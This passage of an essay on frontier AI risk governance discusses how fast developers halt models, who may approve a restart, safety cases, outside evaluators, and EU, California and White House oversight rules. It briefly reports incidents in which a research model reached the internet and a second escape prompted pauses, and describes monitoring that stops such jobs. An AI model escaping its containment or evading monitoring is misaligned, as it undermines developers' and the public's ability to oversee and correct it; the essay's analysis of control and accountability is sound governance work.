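But the 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic rule has decided to halt the model. If monitoring takes 15 minutes and the teams use their full 30, the model runs for nearly 46 minutes, and the halt accounts for about 1 percent of that time. Faster decisions would therefore save much more time than a faster halt.

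OpenAI has automated one of those decisions. If monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system now stops the job and alerts security staff, according to the news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This is sensible because stopping a job by mistake wastes computing time, while failing to stop one could harm another company. For less clear alerts, OpenAI could name one person on each shift who must stop the job or record a reason for letting it run.

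### Who may lift it

Restarting needs a stricter rule than stopping. After the July breach, OpenAI reviewed research jobs one at a time to determine whether each could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Reviewing each job is better than lifting every restriction on a fixed date. But in its account, OpenAI does not say which role approved each restart or what evidence that person needed.

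The Alignment Forum essay *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* argues that this gap is common. Its author used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search the literature for conditions that would justify resuming after a pause, and found no numbers or solid framework. The usual condition was that risk had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the essay calls tautological. One exception was security against model theft, for which the research organization RAND has defined five levels of protection.

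The essay cites a proposal by the researchers Alaga and Schuett to set a higher standard for ending a pause than for avoiding one. The airline could likewise switch the AI off after two wrong clearances in a month, and might require 3,000 inspections without a wrong clearance before switching it back on. If a month with only one wrong clearance were enough, an AI near the limit could go on and off repeatedly without anyone fixing it.

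The restart record for a frontier model could list the flaw that caused the halt, the test showing that engineers had fixed it, and the person who accepted the remaining risk. Even a fast halt gives much less protection if the team waiting for the computers approves its own restart.

### Safety cases and reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff and release to customers. A model now also needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞 reports that the reviews assess both the model and its safeguards.

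The move from research to internal use matters because OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, while a model that staff use can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Each of the Pentagon's two reviews of an autonomous weapon requires three named officials to agree, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision but is not always required to.

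OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can emerge as models grow.

That candor is useful because the Nimrod's safety case falsely reassured the people who signed for it. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and how to investigate incidents. To support a real acceptance of risk, a safety case would also need a reader who can refuse it and has enough time to find its weak points before the computers are ready.

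### What outside review added at Anthropic

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held.

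METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's progress. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

Outside review gave the public a second opinion on the report Anthropic had used to defend its position. An internal reviewer might have reached the same view without the public learning of it. The timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

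However, the review gave METR no power to stop Anthropic from relying on the August report, even if METR disagreed with it.

OpenAI is trying a closer form of outside review. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes placing assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. On-site assessors can ask follow-up questions that a written report would not answer, but they may also become reluctant to criticize people they see every day.

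### What governments require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for models that pose systemic risks. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, decide whether each model's systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead, and define who oversees, manages and checks those risks. Each company chooses who fills these roles. OpenAI has given oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary, though a subsidiary's directors may find it hard to resist a decision made at headquarters.

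California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally, which matters after the Hugging Face breach. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

California's approach makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because a promise to "consider appropriate action" is much harder to break than a promise to pause within 30 minutes. The state could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to name the role that accepts the remaining risk and the role that can order a halt.

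The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. According to *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026), it includes outside assessment and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board, but it does not create a public authority that can demand access, set conditions or impose penalties. Under the accord, a company can still proceed after an assessor identifies a danger.

The accord's commitments also cover internal safety teams, outside auditors and standards for internal controls. Those standards could close several of the gaps described here if they required each company to record who accepted a risk, who objected and who approved a restart.

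### Who speaks for the public

Frontier developers have several possible substitutes for the US military's user representative, but none has quite the same role:

| Possible substitute | What it can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board committee | Review decisions, which the full board can reverse | It doesn't have to agree first, and directors are also responsible for the company |
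| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | See a release decision beforehand and choose some directors | It has no vote on the release |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Find errors and publish them | The company controls their access and can reject their conclusions |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Check the company's controls | The company hires them, and they don't represent the public |
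| The EU's AI Office | Demand information and enforce the law | It doesn't sign for each release, and it answers only to Europeans |

OpenAI's board has the strongest power on this list because it can reverse a decision. A veto before release would be stronger still, because withdrawing a model already released to millions of people can't undo the harm the model has caused. The board could require its committee's agreement before leadership accepts a Critical risk.

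Choosing someone to speak for the public is harder than choosing a commander to speak for a squadron. People disagree about how much danger they would accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software, and those most exposed to a cyberattack may live in countries where the developer has no office. A government has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept than a committee picked by the company. But few officials have the technical knowledge to make that decision, and a government that wants to beat a rival may accept more risk than its citizens would.

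### Who accepts the total

No executive at a single developer can accept the risk from the whole industry. If ten developers each accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the public would face a combined risk of about 1 in 100, which nobody had accepted.

Some companies also judge their own risk by comparison with competitors. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument is that holding back a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is already available. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards fall across the industry, because each company would consider only the small risk it adds to a total that already includes what the others have added.

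*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists a wide range of unsolved problems and sorts them by cause. Some exist because experts disagree on the science, some because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and some because companies fail to do what experts already agree on. Sorting them this way helps show who should act, since better research could settle a dispute about how to test a model but won't make a company appoint someone to sign for residual risk.

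Ziosi and colleagues explain why even one model's total is hard to estimate. Risk management usually begins with a product's intended use, and older AI standards assumed systems with narrow purposes. A frontier model has no such boundary, so its developer also has to consider misuse and unexpected combinations with other software. Most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Unlike the airline, which could count its authorizations, a developer will always have an incomplete list of hazards.

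The researchers left out risk governance, including monitoring, recording and reporting, to keep their project manageable. They cover how to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but largely leave out who should answer for that decision. Defense practice can help here, because defense organizations assigned people to sign off on risks long before engineers could measure every risk well.

A developer could start by having one executive accept the combined risk of all its models, including those in research, at least once a year. The record of that acceptance would list the dangers nobody could quantify. Only governments could set a limit for the whole industry, and they would need comparable risk estimates from every developer. The low scores for stating risk tolerance suggest such estimates are a long way off.

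### Why executives keep the decision

Developers defend executive control partly because tests alone cannot determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI calls that decision "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A rigid rule could block a harmless model because of a flawed test, or pass a dangerous one that happened to perform badly when tested. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain.

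Secrecy is another possible reason, because details of a model's abilities could help competitors or, where weapons are concerned, criminals. This is a good argument for limiting who sees the evidence, but a weaker one against an outside signer, because governments already give cleared officials access to such secrets.

Executives can also fund safety measures, and in this respect a chief executive is a far better signer than the airline's supervisor. OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. An outside evaluator could recommend such measures, but someone who controls the budget had to approve them.

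The same control creates the conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic are heading for stock market listings, and an executive who delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. OpenAI's pauses are evidence that executives will sometimes accept that risk. But the pauses followed a break-in at another company and a second escape, so they are weak evidence of what executives would do if the warning were a disputed test result.

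Matt Calkins, the chief executive of the software company Appian, argues in an interview with Vellante that governments should require AI developers to prevent damage beforehand, as they do with banks and power plants. Such a requirement need not take release decisions away from executives. An airline's managers run its flights, but they can't approve their own minimum equipment list. Similarly, a developer's chief executive could still refuse or delay any model, but would need the agreement of someone they can't dismiss to release a model rated Critical or restart one after a breach.
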